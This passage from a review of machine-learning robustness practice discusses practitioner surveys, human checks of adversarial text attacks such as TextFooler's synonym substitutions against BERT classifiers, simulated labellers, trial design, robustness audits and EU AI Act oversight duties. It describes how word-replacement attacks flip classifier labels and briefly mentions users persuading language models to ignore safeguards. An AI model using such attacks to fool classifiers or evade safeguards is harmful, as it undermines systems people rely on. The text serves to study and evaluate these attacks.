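User feedback is easy to collect, but people only report the errors they notice. A shopper can tell that a recommendation is silly, but a blind person in an unfamiliar building may have no reason to doubt an app that calls the kitchen a dining room. In the survey by Gao and colleagues, collecting feedback about failures had the lowest average score of all the practices, 2.86 out of 4, and about one respondent in eight never did it. Some thought it wasn't part of a software engineer's job.

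The 30 people in the 2025 survey are a weak basis for percentages. The researchers recruited through LinkedIn, Reddit, mailing lists and personal contacts. Of the 85 people who agreed to take part, 33 finished, and three of the 30 in the final sample had never put a model into use. The researchers ran the survey to support their own proposal, ML-On-Rails, a protocol that wraps a model in checks and returns an error code when a check fails. The list of challenges included the problems the protocol is meant to solve.

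Eighty percent of participants agreed that the protocol detected out-of-distribution data effectively, but they judged it from an illustrated example and could hardly have known whether it did. Abdelkader and colleagues describe a confidence threshold as the basic technique for this check, and it misses mistakes that a model makes with high confidence. Participants also rated "out-of-distribution data" as one of the hardest terms to understand and explain, which may be a better indication of the distance between research and practice than their approval of the protocol.

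### Why defences against attack are rare

Practitioners seem to worry less about attacks than about ordinary failures. Few of the 18 people who judged the room classifier brought up attacks, and fewer than a third of the 30 survey participants put them among their top five problems. Yet 77% of the same 30 agreed that software around a model should check its inputs for security violations. The top-five question is probably a better guide to how a team would spend its time, because it forced people to leave some problems out, whereas they could agree that any number of safeguards were important.

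One likely reason is that the best-known defences protect against attacks that many companies haven't experienced. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training, for example, guards against tiny changes to an image's pixels. The developers Gao and colleagues interviewed were more concerned about users who persuade a language model to ignore its safeguards or try to extract private data. They responded by filtering inputs and outputs, and with ordinary security measures such as encrypting data and keeping it on the company's own machines.

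Defences can also make a product worse. In the survey of developers, 64% agreed that trading performance against protection was a challenge, and 14% disagreed. One interviewee said that more safety usually meant giving up some usefulness or efficiency. Adversarial training reduced performance in some of Taori and colleagues' tests. A manager who has never seen an attack may reasonably hesitate to adopt a defence that makes the product worse for every customer.

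Some practitioners may also think they are protected when they aren't. One developer expected fewer adversarial attacks on models stored in the safetensors file format. The format is meant to prevent malicious code from being hidden in a model's files, but it doesn't stop someone from giving the model an altered image.

ML-On-Rails notifies the sender when it detects an adversarial input. Several survey participants objected that an attacker could use this notification to work out how the defence operates, and recommended returning a generic error message and logging the details privately. Another participant worried about the work of setting up the checks for each model.

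These answers suggest, but don't establish, why companies rarely adopt defences. A team might lack the staff, consider the risk small, or never have heard of the method, and each reason would call for a different remedy.

### Neglect or good sense?

These studies could be read as evidence that practitioners neglect robustness. Sixteen of 18 didn't mention that users' photographs might be darker or blurrier than the training pictures, even after the interviewers had told them where both came from. Most had to be prompted before they discussed hidden failures, and few tested their guesses about causes. They are unlikely to have evaluated and rejected the research tools, because they had mostly never heard of them.

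The other reading is that simple methods suit practitioners' circumstances better than published ones. The engineers who ran live systems had thought a good deal about failure, and they retrained often, released models gradually, kept replacements ready and turned failures into tests. Any engineer on duty can understand a rule that blocks replies containing a time, and can remove it if it causes trouble. A specialised method for distribution shift needs someone who can maintain it, and may not work on the shift that occurs.

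Some research supports the second reading. The engineers' preference for fresh data fits Taori and colleagues' finding that larger and more varied training sets help against natural shifts. The tools that Balayn and colleagues' participants ignored are also unproven. In Johnson and colleagues' study, people who used two such tools still described many of a model's failures wrongly, so practitioners who had never heard of these tools may have lost little by not using them.

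But the engineers' satisfaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because Shankar and colleagues interviewed people who had managed to keep models in use, and an engineer can't report drift that nobody detected. Retraining also helps only after the model has met the new conditions and somebody has supplied the right answers. That delay is acceptable for a shop whose customers see a few poor recommendations for a day.

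Users of the room classifier may not notice its mistakes, it has no stream of correct answers to learn from, and a mistake could lead someone towards a hot stove. It therefore needs most of its testing before release, the stage where the evidence that practitioners neglect testing is strongest.

Few people asked what a blind person's photographs would look like, though somebody could have found out in an afternoon by taking pictures with a phone in a few ordinary homes and running them through the model. Lack of time or money doesn't explain this omission, as it can when a team doesn't learn a new debugging tool or train a model against attacks.

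## What robustness studies leave out when they involve people

Tocchetti and colleagues claim in a 2024 survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* that only a minority of robustness studies involve people, and that these studies tend to disregard the difficulties those people face in practice. Some of the studies involve people only implicitly, because the method needs somebody's labels or judgement but the paper takes these for granted.

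Tocchetti and colleagues also knew of no study of the gap between robustness research and what practitioners do. The closest work they named was Shankar and colleagues' interviews with engineers.

One of their examples is the soft-label experiment by Peterson and colleagues, which they call promising but think could draw on existing research about checking crowdworkers' answers and making tasks less ambiguous. "Disregard" seems too harsh a word for this experiment, which included attention checks and reported the workers' pay. But its soft labels couldn't distinguish answers that workers rushed from answers they were really unsure about.

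### How the survey chose its papers

Tocchetti and colleagues searched four databases in July 2022. Each of their 156 queries combined three terms, such as "robustness", "artificial intelligence" and "human-in-the-loop". They collected about 100,000 records. Removing duplicates left 45,400, and removing papers from before 2012 left 35,800. They kept 1,800 after reading the abstracts, then analysed 560 papers and summarised about 370.

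The search was large but not exhaustive. In a preprint of the survey, Tocchetti and colleagues mention that they took at most 200 papers per query, which allows 31,200 per database. Google Scholar supplied about 31,000 and Semantic Scholar 30,800, so nearly every query to those two must have reached the limit and left out any papers ranked lower. The choice of search terms also matters. Only four of the 26 options for the third term mention humans, and the options did not include "crowdsourcing", "user study" or "practitioner".

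While reading abstracts, the researchers also excluded papers that require specialist knowledge, such as those on healthcare. This made the work manageable, but it could have removed studies in which experts take part, such as radiologists correcting a model, and hospitals are among the most likely places for such studies. The researchers then removed papers on topics that came up only once, which makes unusual kinds of research more likely to be left out.

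The survey's introduction and discussion both call studies that involve people a minority, which is plausible, but neither gives a number. The claim about practitioners is partly out of date, because researchers have since used interviews and questionnaires to ask them about failures (the room-classifier study shares two authors with the survey). The charge that researchers disregard people's difficulties is easier to check, by looking at what particular studies did.

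### Looking for a count

A later review, *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), covers some of the same topics. The researchers included practitioners and empirical studies in their search and selected 606 studies to read in full. They selected only studies that connected robustness with an activity such as testing, monitoring or governance, so even a count of the people in these studies would not show what share of all robustness research involves people.

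Studies that introduce attacks that alter a text to fool a model usually involve people, but only in a limited way. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) lists 15 papers that introduced such attacks. In 12 of them, people checked the altered texts in some way. Eight of those 12 papers used between two and six people, one used 20, and one used 297. The number isn't available for the other two.

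### Labellers who are never wrong

A simulated human is a program that stands in for a person in an experiment, often by returning the correct label. Simulated humans are common in research on active learning, where an algorithm picks the examples for a person to label. Researchers take a public dataset that is already labelled, hide the labels, and reveal each one when the algorithm picks that example. Margatina and Aletras explain in *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) that experiments with live labellers are too laborious and expensive for most academic research.

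According to *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021), much of this work assumes a single annotator who knows everything and is always available. Real annotators may lack expertise, get tired or answer maliciously, and some examples take them longer than others.

These differences can change which method looks best. In an invented example, two algorithms each choose 1,000 photographs for labelling. One chooses at random, and 100 of its photographs are hard to recognise. The other looks for hard cases, and 800 of its photographs are hard. A human labeller takes 2 seconds over an easy photograph and mislabels 2% of them, but takes 10 seconds over a hard one and mislabels 20%.

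| | Random choice | Hard cases preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels from a simulated human | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong labels from a real labeller | 38 | 164 |
| Real labeller's time | 47 minutes | 140 minutes |

In a simulation, both algorithms receive 1,000 correct labels and appear to require the same effort. With a real labeller, the one that selects more hard cases gets over four times as many wrong labels, and the labelling takes three times as long. It may still be the better method, because a model can learn more from hard cases, but the simulation leaves out its main disadvantage. Zhang and Evans's results suggest that images that are hard for models also tend to be hard for people.

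Simulation can also make a method look worse than it is. Margatina and Aletras argue that results on existing labelled datasets might be a lower bound on how well active learning works on real data. One possible reason is that public datasets have usually been cleaned already, so an algorithm that is good at avoiding useless examples has few to avoid.

### Would a reader accept the altered text?

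Attacks on text need some standard for which changes are acceptable, and researchers have often assumed that their programs met it.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that replaces words with near-synonyms until a classifier's answer changes. To check the results, two native English speakers per task judged altered versions of 100 sentences from each of two datasets. In one task, they rated each altered sentence as similar to the original, dissimilar, or in between.

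Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, repeated the check more strictly. They point out that people tend to call two texts similar if they share most of their words, even when the meanings differ. So they asked ten crowdworkers per text whether the changes preserved its meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and those of an older program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed.

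In one film review, TextFooler changed the praise "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would label the two versions the same way, but the new label is counted in the attack's success rate as a mistake by the classifier.

Morris and colleagues then used people's judgements to set stricter limits. TextFooler had allowed a replacement word if its similarity to the original was at least 0.5, where 1 means identical. The researchers raised this minimum to 0.9 after asking people about pairs of words. They also set a similar limit for whole sentences and rejected changes that introduced errors a grammar checker could find. The table compares the original program with the stricter one on three collections of reviews.

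| Reviews | Meaning preserved, before | Meaning preserved, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Businesses (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Films (single sentences) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

The classifier rarely withstands word replacements in the "before" figures but usually does in the "after" figures, and the difference comes entirely from which changes count as acceptable.

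The standard also affects training. The original program produced 7,382 adversarial examples from 9,595 film sentences, while the stricter one produced only 825 from the same sentences. Adding the larger set to the training data lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding the smaller set raised it slightly. Neither set made the classifier significantly harder to attack.

Dyrmishi and colleagues extended these checks to nine attacks and 378 participants. Each participant read short reviews, some of them altered, and judged whether each was positive or negative and whether a computer had altered it. Participants gave 71.9% of the altered reviews the original label. The researchers emphasise the other 28.1%, but participants also disagreed with the dataset's label on 11.2% of the unaltered reviews, so the alterations account for about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

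The average combines very different results for different attacks. For two of them, people gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. For four others, including TextFooler (85.9%), the rate was not significantly different from the rate for unaltered reviews.

TextFooler did better here than in the study by Morris and colleagues because a review can lose some of its meaning and still be clearly positive. For *AdvExpander* (2020), crowdworkers judged whether pairs of questions altered by TextFooler had the same meaning. Their accuracy fell to 71.5%, mostly because of poor synonyms, such as "mechanised" for "mechanical" in "mechanical engineer". An attack that passes a human check on film reviews may therefore fail one on another task.

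The altered reviews also looked odd to participants, who suspected a computer of altering 60.3% of them, compared with 21.4% of the originals. Both figures would probably be lower for ordinary readers, because the questionnaire had told participants to expect altered texts. Whether oddness matters depends on the attacker's purpose. A phishing email has to look as if a person wrote it, but people who want a pirated document won't mind if someone has altered it to get past a filter.

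A program is a poor substitute for these checks. Participants reported grammatical errors in 38.9% of the altered reviews, while a grammar checker found errors in 17.7%. As the attacks replaced more words, the checker found more errors, but people reported fewer.

The nine attacks date from 2018 to 2021. A current language model could probably write more natural text than they did, but the text could still have the wrong label, as many of Ziegler and colleagues' machine-written paraphrases did.

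### Stand-ins for experts

Researchers often recruit crowdworkers or students for tasks that experts or practitioners would do in reality. Adebayo and colleagues designed their study with engineers in mind, but only about half of their participants had ever trained a model. Crowdworkers are well suited to questions about what ordinary readers notice, but less so when the answer depends on experience. If Ziegler and colleagues had relied only on contractors, they might have missed the more blatant failures that members of their own team found, and their classifier would have seemed safer than it was.

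Language models are a newer stand-in for the expert. *Human Still Wins over LLM* (2023) compared GPT-4 with a small model trained on domain experts' labels, using four specialist labelling tasks in three fields. Active learning was used to choose the small model's training examples. After a few rounds, the small model matched or outperformed GPT-4, which had seen only a few examples of each task. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the comparison needs repeating with current models. Even a language model that labels well can't report what an expert would find tedious or confusing about the task.

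Real experts can also be the wrong participants. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found several studies with only two or three expert participants. They warn that experts who helped develop a method can be far too confident that they understand it. A team that tests a tool only on the two doctors who helped design it will learn little about how other doctors would use it.

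### Time, money and disagreement

Wu and colleagues' survey lists 28 representative studies of people helping with data and gives numerical results for 14. Only one of these results measures speed, a 35% gain in annotation, and nearly all the rest are scores for the model or its output. Some of the other studies may report labelling time, but a reader comparing methods in the survey would not see it.

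Leaving out the time people spend can reverse a study's conclusion about which method takes less human effort. Collins and colleagues' full soft labels needed far fewer people than plain votes but about twice as much total time, which we know only because the researchers timed both.

Averages can hide disagreement between people in much the same way. Suppose ten judges rate whether an altered review keeps its meaning. Five choose 5, three choose 4, one chooses 2 and one chooses 1. The average is

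(5 × 5 + 3 × 4 + 2 + 1) ÷ 10 = 4.0

The review passes Morris and colleagues' test, although two of the ten readers think its meaning has changed. Disagreement on this scale is realistic, since in their study an average of only 5.1 judges out of ten chose the most common answer, rising to 5.6 at the stricter limit they adopted. Unlike many researchers, they published these figures.

Once a dataset has lost this information, later researchers can't recover it. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024) describes a method that chooses both which text to label and which person to ask, so that a model can learn from different opinions. The paper tests the method with simulated annotators on three existing datasets. In two of them, no text had labels from every annotator, so the program could only choose among people who had already labelled that text. The method did worse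 on these two datasets, and the paper gives the missing labels as a likely reason.

### Scoring the tool instead of its user

Explanation tools are supposed to help people understand a model, but Suh and colleagues found few papers that had tested them with people. With a librarian's help, they found 18,254 papers from the past decade whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or something similar. They searched these for phrases such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation", which appeared in 253. After reading the 253 and setting aside 16 as off topic, they found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested a method with people.

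The percentage is unreliable because Suh and colleagues never read the other 18,001 papers. They counted these as untested only because the titles and abstracts lacked the phrases they searched for. The search required a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so "a user study with 200 participants" would not have matched. The true number is therefore at least 128 and could be much higher.

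Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would only raise the figure to 7%. But they also cite an earlier review by Nauta and others of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested its method with users, almost 30 times their own figure. Conference papers may be better than average, so a fifth could be too high for the whole field, but that figure comes from reading the papers. By either estimate, most methods for explaining models to people are published without being tested on people.

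Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and many left out the participants' expertise or their relationship to the authors. Some only asked people whether an explanation was understandable, or to compare it with an obviously bad one. These questions measure whether people like an explanation, and they could like one that leads them to trust a faulty model.

Assistive technology, such as the room classifier for blind users, has the same problem. *Reporting Risks in AI-based Assistive Technology Research* (2024) covers 100 papers, 85 of which presented a working system or examples of its output. Researchers had tested only 27 of the 85 with people.

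Johnson and colleagues tested leading slice discovery algorithms with people and found that a benchmark score can be a poor guide to what users achieve.

### Why researchers leave people out

The usual explanation for these omissions is expense, which varies with the research question. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per judgement of meaning. At that rate, ten judgements on each of 100 texts cost $60 before the platform's fees. Dyrmishi and colleagues paid £3 to each of roughly 200 participants recruited through a crowdwork site, or about £600. A laboratory that can afford to train language models can afford these amounts. But Kaushik and colleagues' randomised study cost about $50,000, and hiring radiologists would cost more.

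Studies with people also take longer to set up than experiments with stored labels, which can start the same day. Universities commonly require an ethics review, and researchers have to write instructions, recruit participants and deal with careless answers. Dyrmishi and colleagues admitted only adults because the reviews participants read might contain offensive language.

Studies with simulated humans are also easier to repeat. A simulated human gives every method the same answers, so a difference in results can't be due to one method getting a better labeller. Researchers can also test far more variants. *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* compared four ways of choosing annotators and two ways of choosing texts on seven tasks, for up to 56 combinations. With live annotators, each combination would need new labels, because each asks different people about different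 texts.

The omission may also help a paper get published, because a new attack looks better if it succeeds more often, and the easiest way to achieve this is to accept worse alterations. TextFooler's designers reported a higher success rate than GeneticAttack's. When Morris and colleagues gave both search methods the same limits, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (95.0% against 91.1% with loose limits, and 12.0% against 10.6% with strict ones), though it queried the classifier over 40 times as often. The apparent progress in fooling classifiers had therefore come from a more lenient standard, which a careful human check would have exposed.

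Suh and colleagues also mention the objection that people are biased and that a representative group is hard to assemble. They answer that the same problems affect the datasets researchers use to measure accuracy. People with biases made those datasets too, and nobody takes this as a reason to stop measuring accuracy.

### When a simulated human is enough

A simulated human is a fair first step for testing whether an algorithm can use good answers. Ross and colleagues used a program to mark the irrelevant pixels when they tested their penalty for wrong reasons. If the penalty had failed with perfect marks, there would have been little point in paying people to make imperfect ones. Its success shows only that the method can work if people mark the right pixels.

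Researchers can make the test harder by having the program give some wrong answers, but those answers need to resemble people's mistakes. Suppose five simulated labellers each get 20% of images wrong, independently of one another. A majority vote is then wrong only 5.8% of the time, so taking more votes seems to solve the problem. If real labellers all get the same 20% wrong, the vote is still wrong 20% of the time, and paying for more labellers doesn't help.

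Stored labels are a reasonable substitute for someone who names the animal in a clear photograph, since most people would give the same answer within seconds. They are a much worse substitute for the quality engineers in the factory-inspection study, who would have to notice a false alarm during a busy shift, decide whether a faint scratch counts as a defect, and remember what they decided about a similar scratch last week.

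## How to study and support the people who make models robust

Researchers have to study quality engineers themselves to learn how they judge a faint scratch at the end of a long shift, because stored labels can't show this. The right method depends on the question. Researchers can use interviews and observation to find out what people do, surveys to find out how common it is, and randomised trials to test whether a tool helps. To find out whether the help lasts, they have to study the tool's use in real projects.

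### Asking people and watching them work

Interviews are a good way to find practices that researchers hadn't thought of. If 10% of practitioners do something, there is an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) that at least one of 18 randomly chosen interviewees does it. But 18 people are too few to estimate how common the practice is. In Balayn and colleagues' study, two of the 18 practitioners who judged the room classifier worried about natural perturbations. Even if those 18 had been a random sample, the true share of practitioners with that worry could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%.

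Engineers describe their habits from memory and may not mention the steps they skip when a release is due. A researcher who sits beside an engineer for a week will see more, though the engineer may work more carefully while being watched. The researcher also can't tell whether the engineer's habits improve the model, because nobody sees how the same project would have gone without them.

A survey can reach enough people to estimate how common a practice is, if the people who answer resemble those who don't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 practitioners test their models for distribution shift. A survey about robustness interests them, so 30% of them answer, compared with 5% of the others. Of the 100 replies, 60 come from people who test for shift, so the survey's estimate is 60% when the true figure is 20%. Inviting ten times as many people would give the same wrong estimate with a smaller margin of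 error. A survey also can't reveal a practice that is missing from its list of answers, so it makes sense to interview some practitioners first.

Researchers can check what people say against published code. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026), a review of 44 studies, cites an analysis of 53,925 open-source repositories in which simple tools for tracking experiments were much more common than tools for monitoring drift. In another analysis, of 85 projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation, developers logged training results but rarely logged how the model performed on subgroups. However, code doesn't show why developers made these choices, and most companies keep their code private.

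### Finding out whether help lasts

People in a two-hour study use a tool because a researcher has asked them to, but in their own jobs they may drop it after a month because it doesn't work with the company's other software. Nirujan and colleagues found many proposed designs and prototypes but fewer evaluations in realistic production settings or over long periods. They call for long-term studies of how much such tools cost to maintain, how reliable they are and whether organisations keep using them.

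A company that introduces a tool in March and has fewer failures in June can't tell whether the tool was responsible, since the company may also have hired two engineers in April. One solution is to give the tool to teams in random order, for example three of 12 teams each quarter, and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting. But 12 teams are a small sample, and engineers who change teams will take with them what they learned.

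In some fields, acting on a model's prediction can also prevent anyone from finding out whether it was right. Nirujan and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a high-risk prediction leads doctors to treat a patient, and the treatment prevents the event that would have confirmed the prediction. Leaving some patients untreated for comparison is often unethical. One alternative the researchers describe is a registry for medical imaging that uses a language model to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports and compares them with the imaging model's answers. Clinical staff then investigate disagreements. The extracted diagnoses can also be wrong, so a rise in disagreements might come from the language model rather than the imaging model.

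### A trial of a debugging tool

To test whether a new debugging tool helps people make models more robust, researchers could recruit practitioners who build image models and randomly assign each to use either the new tool or their usual tools. If participants chose for themselves, the most motivated might pick the new tool, and their results would make it look better than it is.

Each participant gets the same flawed room classifier, along with its training photographs and a test set, both from the web. They also get a description of the model's future users, who are blind people with phones, and have three hours to repair the model. The outcome is the repaired model's accuracy on a hidden test set of phone photographs from ordinary homes. Participants never see these photographs or their scores on them, because otherwise they could submit version after version and raise the score by trial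 and error without finding the fault.

The group with the new tool needs training, say 30 minutes. The other group should spend the same amount of time practising with its own tools, or the trial will partly measure the benefit of practice. In both groups, people who normally work with a language-model agent should keep using it, since a tool that helps only people without an agent may be of little use to them. Participants will know which tool they have, but a program can score the repaired models without that information.

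Researchers should also name the main outcome before they begin. If they compare the groups on ten unrelated measures and the tool has no effect on any of them, there is still about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) that at least one difference will be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A trial with a single flawed model tests the tool on only a few faults, which the tool may happen to suit. Software that highlights objects, for example, could reveal that the classifier relies on televisions but not that phone photographs are darker. The researchers could add a second model with different faults, and a sound one to see whether the tool leads people to make unnecessary repairs. Even then, the trial couldn't show whether practitioners would choose to use the tool, or whether it would help with a model they had worked on for years.

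### How many people the trial needs

The number of people needed depends on the effect size:

d = (difference between the two groups' average accuracy) ÷ (standard deviation of accuracy within a group)

The standard deviation measures how much people with the same tools differ from one another. A common approximation for the number of people in each group is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test, in which a tool with no effect has a 5% chance of appearing to help or harm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance that the trial detects a real effect of size d.

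With 20 people per group, the trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 standard deviations or larger (the formula gives a d of 0.89, and an exact calculation for small groups gives 0.91). Detecting an effect of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 64 people per group, or 128 in all.

If the standard deviation is 8 percentage points, the trial with 20 per group can reliably detect a tool's benefit only if the tool adds at least about 7 points. A tool that adds 4 points would be well worth having, but the trial would detect its benefit only about a third of the time. Because the measured difference between the groups would have to exceed about 5 points to be statistically significant, a trial that did detect the 4-point benefit would overstate it. A finding of "no significant difference" in such a study therefore doesn't show that the tool doesn't work.

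Trials of this kind are expensive. With 30 minutes of training and three hours of work, 128 people at $100 an hour cost $44,800. Researchers can reduce this by first having everyone repair another model with their usual tools and adjusting the results for skill. If r is the correlation between people's scores on the two tasks, the number needed falls to

n × (1 − r²)

With a correlation of 0.6, the study needs 41 people per group instead of 64. If the first task takes an hour, the total cost falls to $36,900. If it takes three hours, the cost rises to $53,300, although the researchers still have to find only 82 people instead of 128.

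### What to report

Researchers should report who took part, including their jobs, their experience and any connection to the tool's designers. They should also report how much training participants received and how much time they spent, since a tool that adds two points in three hours may not be worth using if it takes a week to learn. The report should include what participants were paid and the exact terms of any bonus, because people rewarded for fooling a model write different questions from people who aren't. Where participants judge or label something, researchers should publish each person's answers so that others can see disagreement that an average would hide.

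Failed repairs are easy to leave out of an analysis because they produce no model to score. Suppose 20 people try to repair a classifier with a new tool. Fifteen submit a working model, with an average gain of 8 points, and the other five give up. In the comparison group, all 20 finish, with an average gain of 6 points. If the researchers drop the five who gave up, the new tool looks 2 points better. If they count each of the five as a gain of zero, since the classifier is no better than before, both groups average 6 points.

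### Questions, lists and clearer instructions

Tocchetti and colleagues argue that researchers have to understand how people currently work before they can fit robustness into existing workflows and tools. Studies of practitioners could then lead to fairly simple kinds of support, such as a bank of the questions that practitioners ask, or should ask, about robustness. For the room classifier, these might include:

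- Who will take the photographs, and with what camera?
- Which objects appear in only one type of room?
- What will a user do if the answer is wrong, and how would anyone find out?

The best evidence for such a question bank is indirect. In the room-classifier study, most of the more experienced people discussed hidden failures only when prompted. They could evidently think about such failures once asked, and a printed question might prompt them too. But discussing a failure in an interview is easier than fixing it, and people may tick off a long list of questions without thinking. Researchers could test the idea by adding to the trial above a third group that gets its usual tools and one page of questions.

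Shared lists of perturbations would help a team decide what to test. General lists include blur and noise, but a blind person's photograph is more likely to be tilted, to cut off half the room or to have a finger over the lens. A useful entry would give the realistic range of severity, the method used to measure it, and a program that produces the perturbation. It would also include the cases where the perturbation changes the right answer or makes it impossible to know, such as a photograph that shows only a white wall and could be of any room.

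In the October 2026 study *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, 110 of 128 practitioners agreed that robustness tests should suit the field in which people use the system. That shows demand for such lists but not that they work. A public list may also lead developers to train only on its entries, which Li and colleagues don't recommend as a route to general robustness. Whoever maintains the list should probably keep a few entries secret for testing.

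Teams can also write down when they expect a model to work. The auditing study recommends an explicit claim that names the system, the behaviour it should maintain, the conditions and the standard it must meet. For example, a team could claim that its classifier names the right room in at least 90% of phone photographs taken by blind people in lit homes. A buyer would then know that the claim doesn't cover homes with the lights off, and a tester would know which photographs to collect.

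Such documents go out of date when the data, the code or the model changes. Nirujan and colleagues describe DocML, a tool that works inside a common data science programming environment. It links the documentation to the code and prompts developers to update the documentation as they work. This should make the documents easier to keep current, though a developer in a hurry can dismiss a prompt.

Better labelling tasks could reduce confusion among labellers. The instructions can include borderline examples and a "can't tell" option, and the screen can show neighbouring frames when an animal may be hidden. These changes are meant to remove disagreement caused by unclear instructions while keeping the disagreement caused by the picture itself, which soft labels depend on.

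Wording also matters, which is why Morris and colleagues asked people about meaning rather than similarity. To test new instructions, researchers can randomly assign labellers to the old or the new version and compare their labels with ones that experts have carefully settled. Measuring only agreement between labellers would be misleading. For example, an instruction to mark a frame as empty unless an animal is clearly visible would increase agreement, but it would also make labellers miss partly hidden animals, such as a coyote behind a bush.

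### What a robustness audit should cover

A robustness test shows how a system behaved under certain conditions. In an audit, somebody judges whether the tests and other evidence support a claim about the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* tries to establish what a robustness audit of any system should include. The researchers derived 43 requirements from 74 papers and asked practitioners to rate each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The 128 people in the final sample gave 5,504 ratings, 81.2% of which were a 4 or a 5.

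The requirements include checking the data for errors, recording what the auditor was not allowed to see, and repeating the audit after important changes. Forty-one requirements were "strongly supported", which the researchers defined as having a median rating of at least 4 and agreement from at least 75% of people. The other two, on deciding which groups to involve most and on changing how a model trains, had 72% and 73% agreement.

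Practitioners also wrote 586 usable comments, most of which led to changes in wording. Two people pointed out that the list didn't cover models, data and services from other companies. The researchers therefore added a 44th requirement, to identify these and say how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. Nobody has rated the new requirement, although it seems particularly relevant to the many developers who build on someone else's model.

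The ratings are a weak guide to what auditors need most. The researchers invited 1,720 people and received 143 responses (8.3%). Of the 128 they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, 40% had less than a year of experience assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. Agreement ranged only from 72% to 88% across the 43 requirements, and people could agree with all of them without having to choose among them. Asking each person to divide 40 hours among the requirements would have revealed more about their priorities.

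Agreement also can't show that a requirement has any effect. The researchers say they have not evaluated the list in real audits. A trial could do this by planting known faults in a system and randomly assigning audit teams to use either the list or their normal procedure. The main outcome would be how many faults each team found, but the trial should also record hours spent and false alarms. If teams with the list found no more faults than the others, the 81.2% would be evidence only that the requirements sound sensible.

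### When a person has to step in

One of the 44 requirements is that an audit should state when a person must review a result, what that person may do, and whether the system can keep running without human approval. The study suggests that review may be necessary when a robustness test fails, when the system repeatedly gives unreliable results, or when continued operation could have serious consequences. Reviewers may be allowed to correct a result, reject an output, approve continued operation or stop the system. The audit should distinguish people who only review from those who can intervene and those who have the final say.

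This requirement obliges a company to have a rule but doesn't specify what the rule should be. In the comments, one practitioner warned against "rubber-stamping", and others wanted the reviewer's role to depend on the risk and the reviewer's expertise.

The invented company that processes 10,000 cases a day could turn the requirement into a precise rule. Each day, its reviewers check a random 100 of the 9,000 answers the model was confident about. If they confirm at least seven errors, an engineer on duty must investigate, and she may switch back to an older model without asking anyone. With the error rates given earlier, reviewers who recognised every error would find seven or more on fewer than 1% of ordinary days, or two or three times a year, but on about 95% of days after the shift. If they approved half of the wrong answers, the rule would trigger on far fewer of the days after the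 shift.

Nirujan and colleagues argue for selective oversight, in which people review only some cases, because constant expert review is expensive and tiring. They leave open when a person should step in, which cases should come first, who should review them, how to settle disagreements and how to use the reviewers' answers. The company's rule specifies when the engineer steps in, but not what happens if she wants to switch models and the product manager objects.

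Such disagreements may have no obvious resolution because, as Nirujan and colleagues note, people use different standards. A statistician may be satisfied that a hospital's model is as accurate as it was last month. A doctor may notice that a patient's estimated risk has moved from 19% to 21%, crossing the 20% threshold for treatment, although nothing about the patient has changed. Both observations are correct, so averaging their opinions wouldn't help. The hospital has to decide in advance whose concern can stop the system.

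The 44 studies in the review offer few concrete methods for assigning responsibility or for building human decisions into a production system. Two reviewers decided which full papers to include, and their agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They settled their differences by discussion, but another team might have chosen different papers and found more on oversight.

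### What the EU AI Act requires

Companies in the European Union will soon have legal duties under the EU AI Act covering human oversight (Article 14) and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples of these systems, such as software that sorts job applications, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery.

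Under Article 14, the company that provides a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The design must also help them stay aware that people tend to rely too much on automated answers. For most systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that the people who oversee it are competent, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

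Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise when it interacts with people, for example through backup systems. Where appropriate, providers also need measures against attacks such as adversarial examples and tampering with training data. They must state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Providers that breach their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

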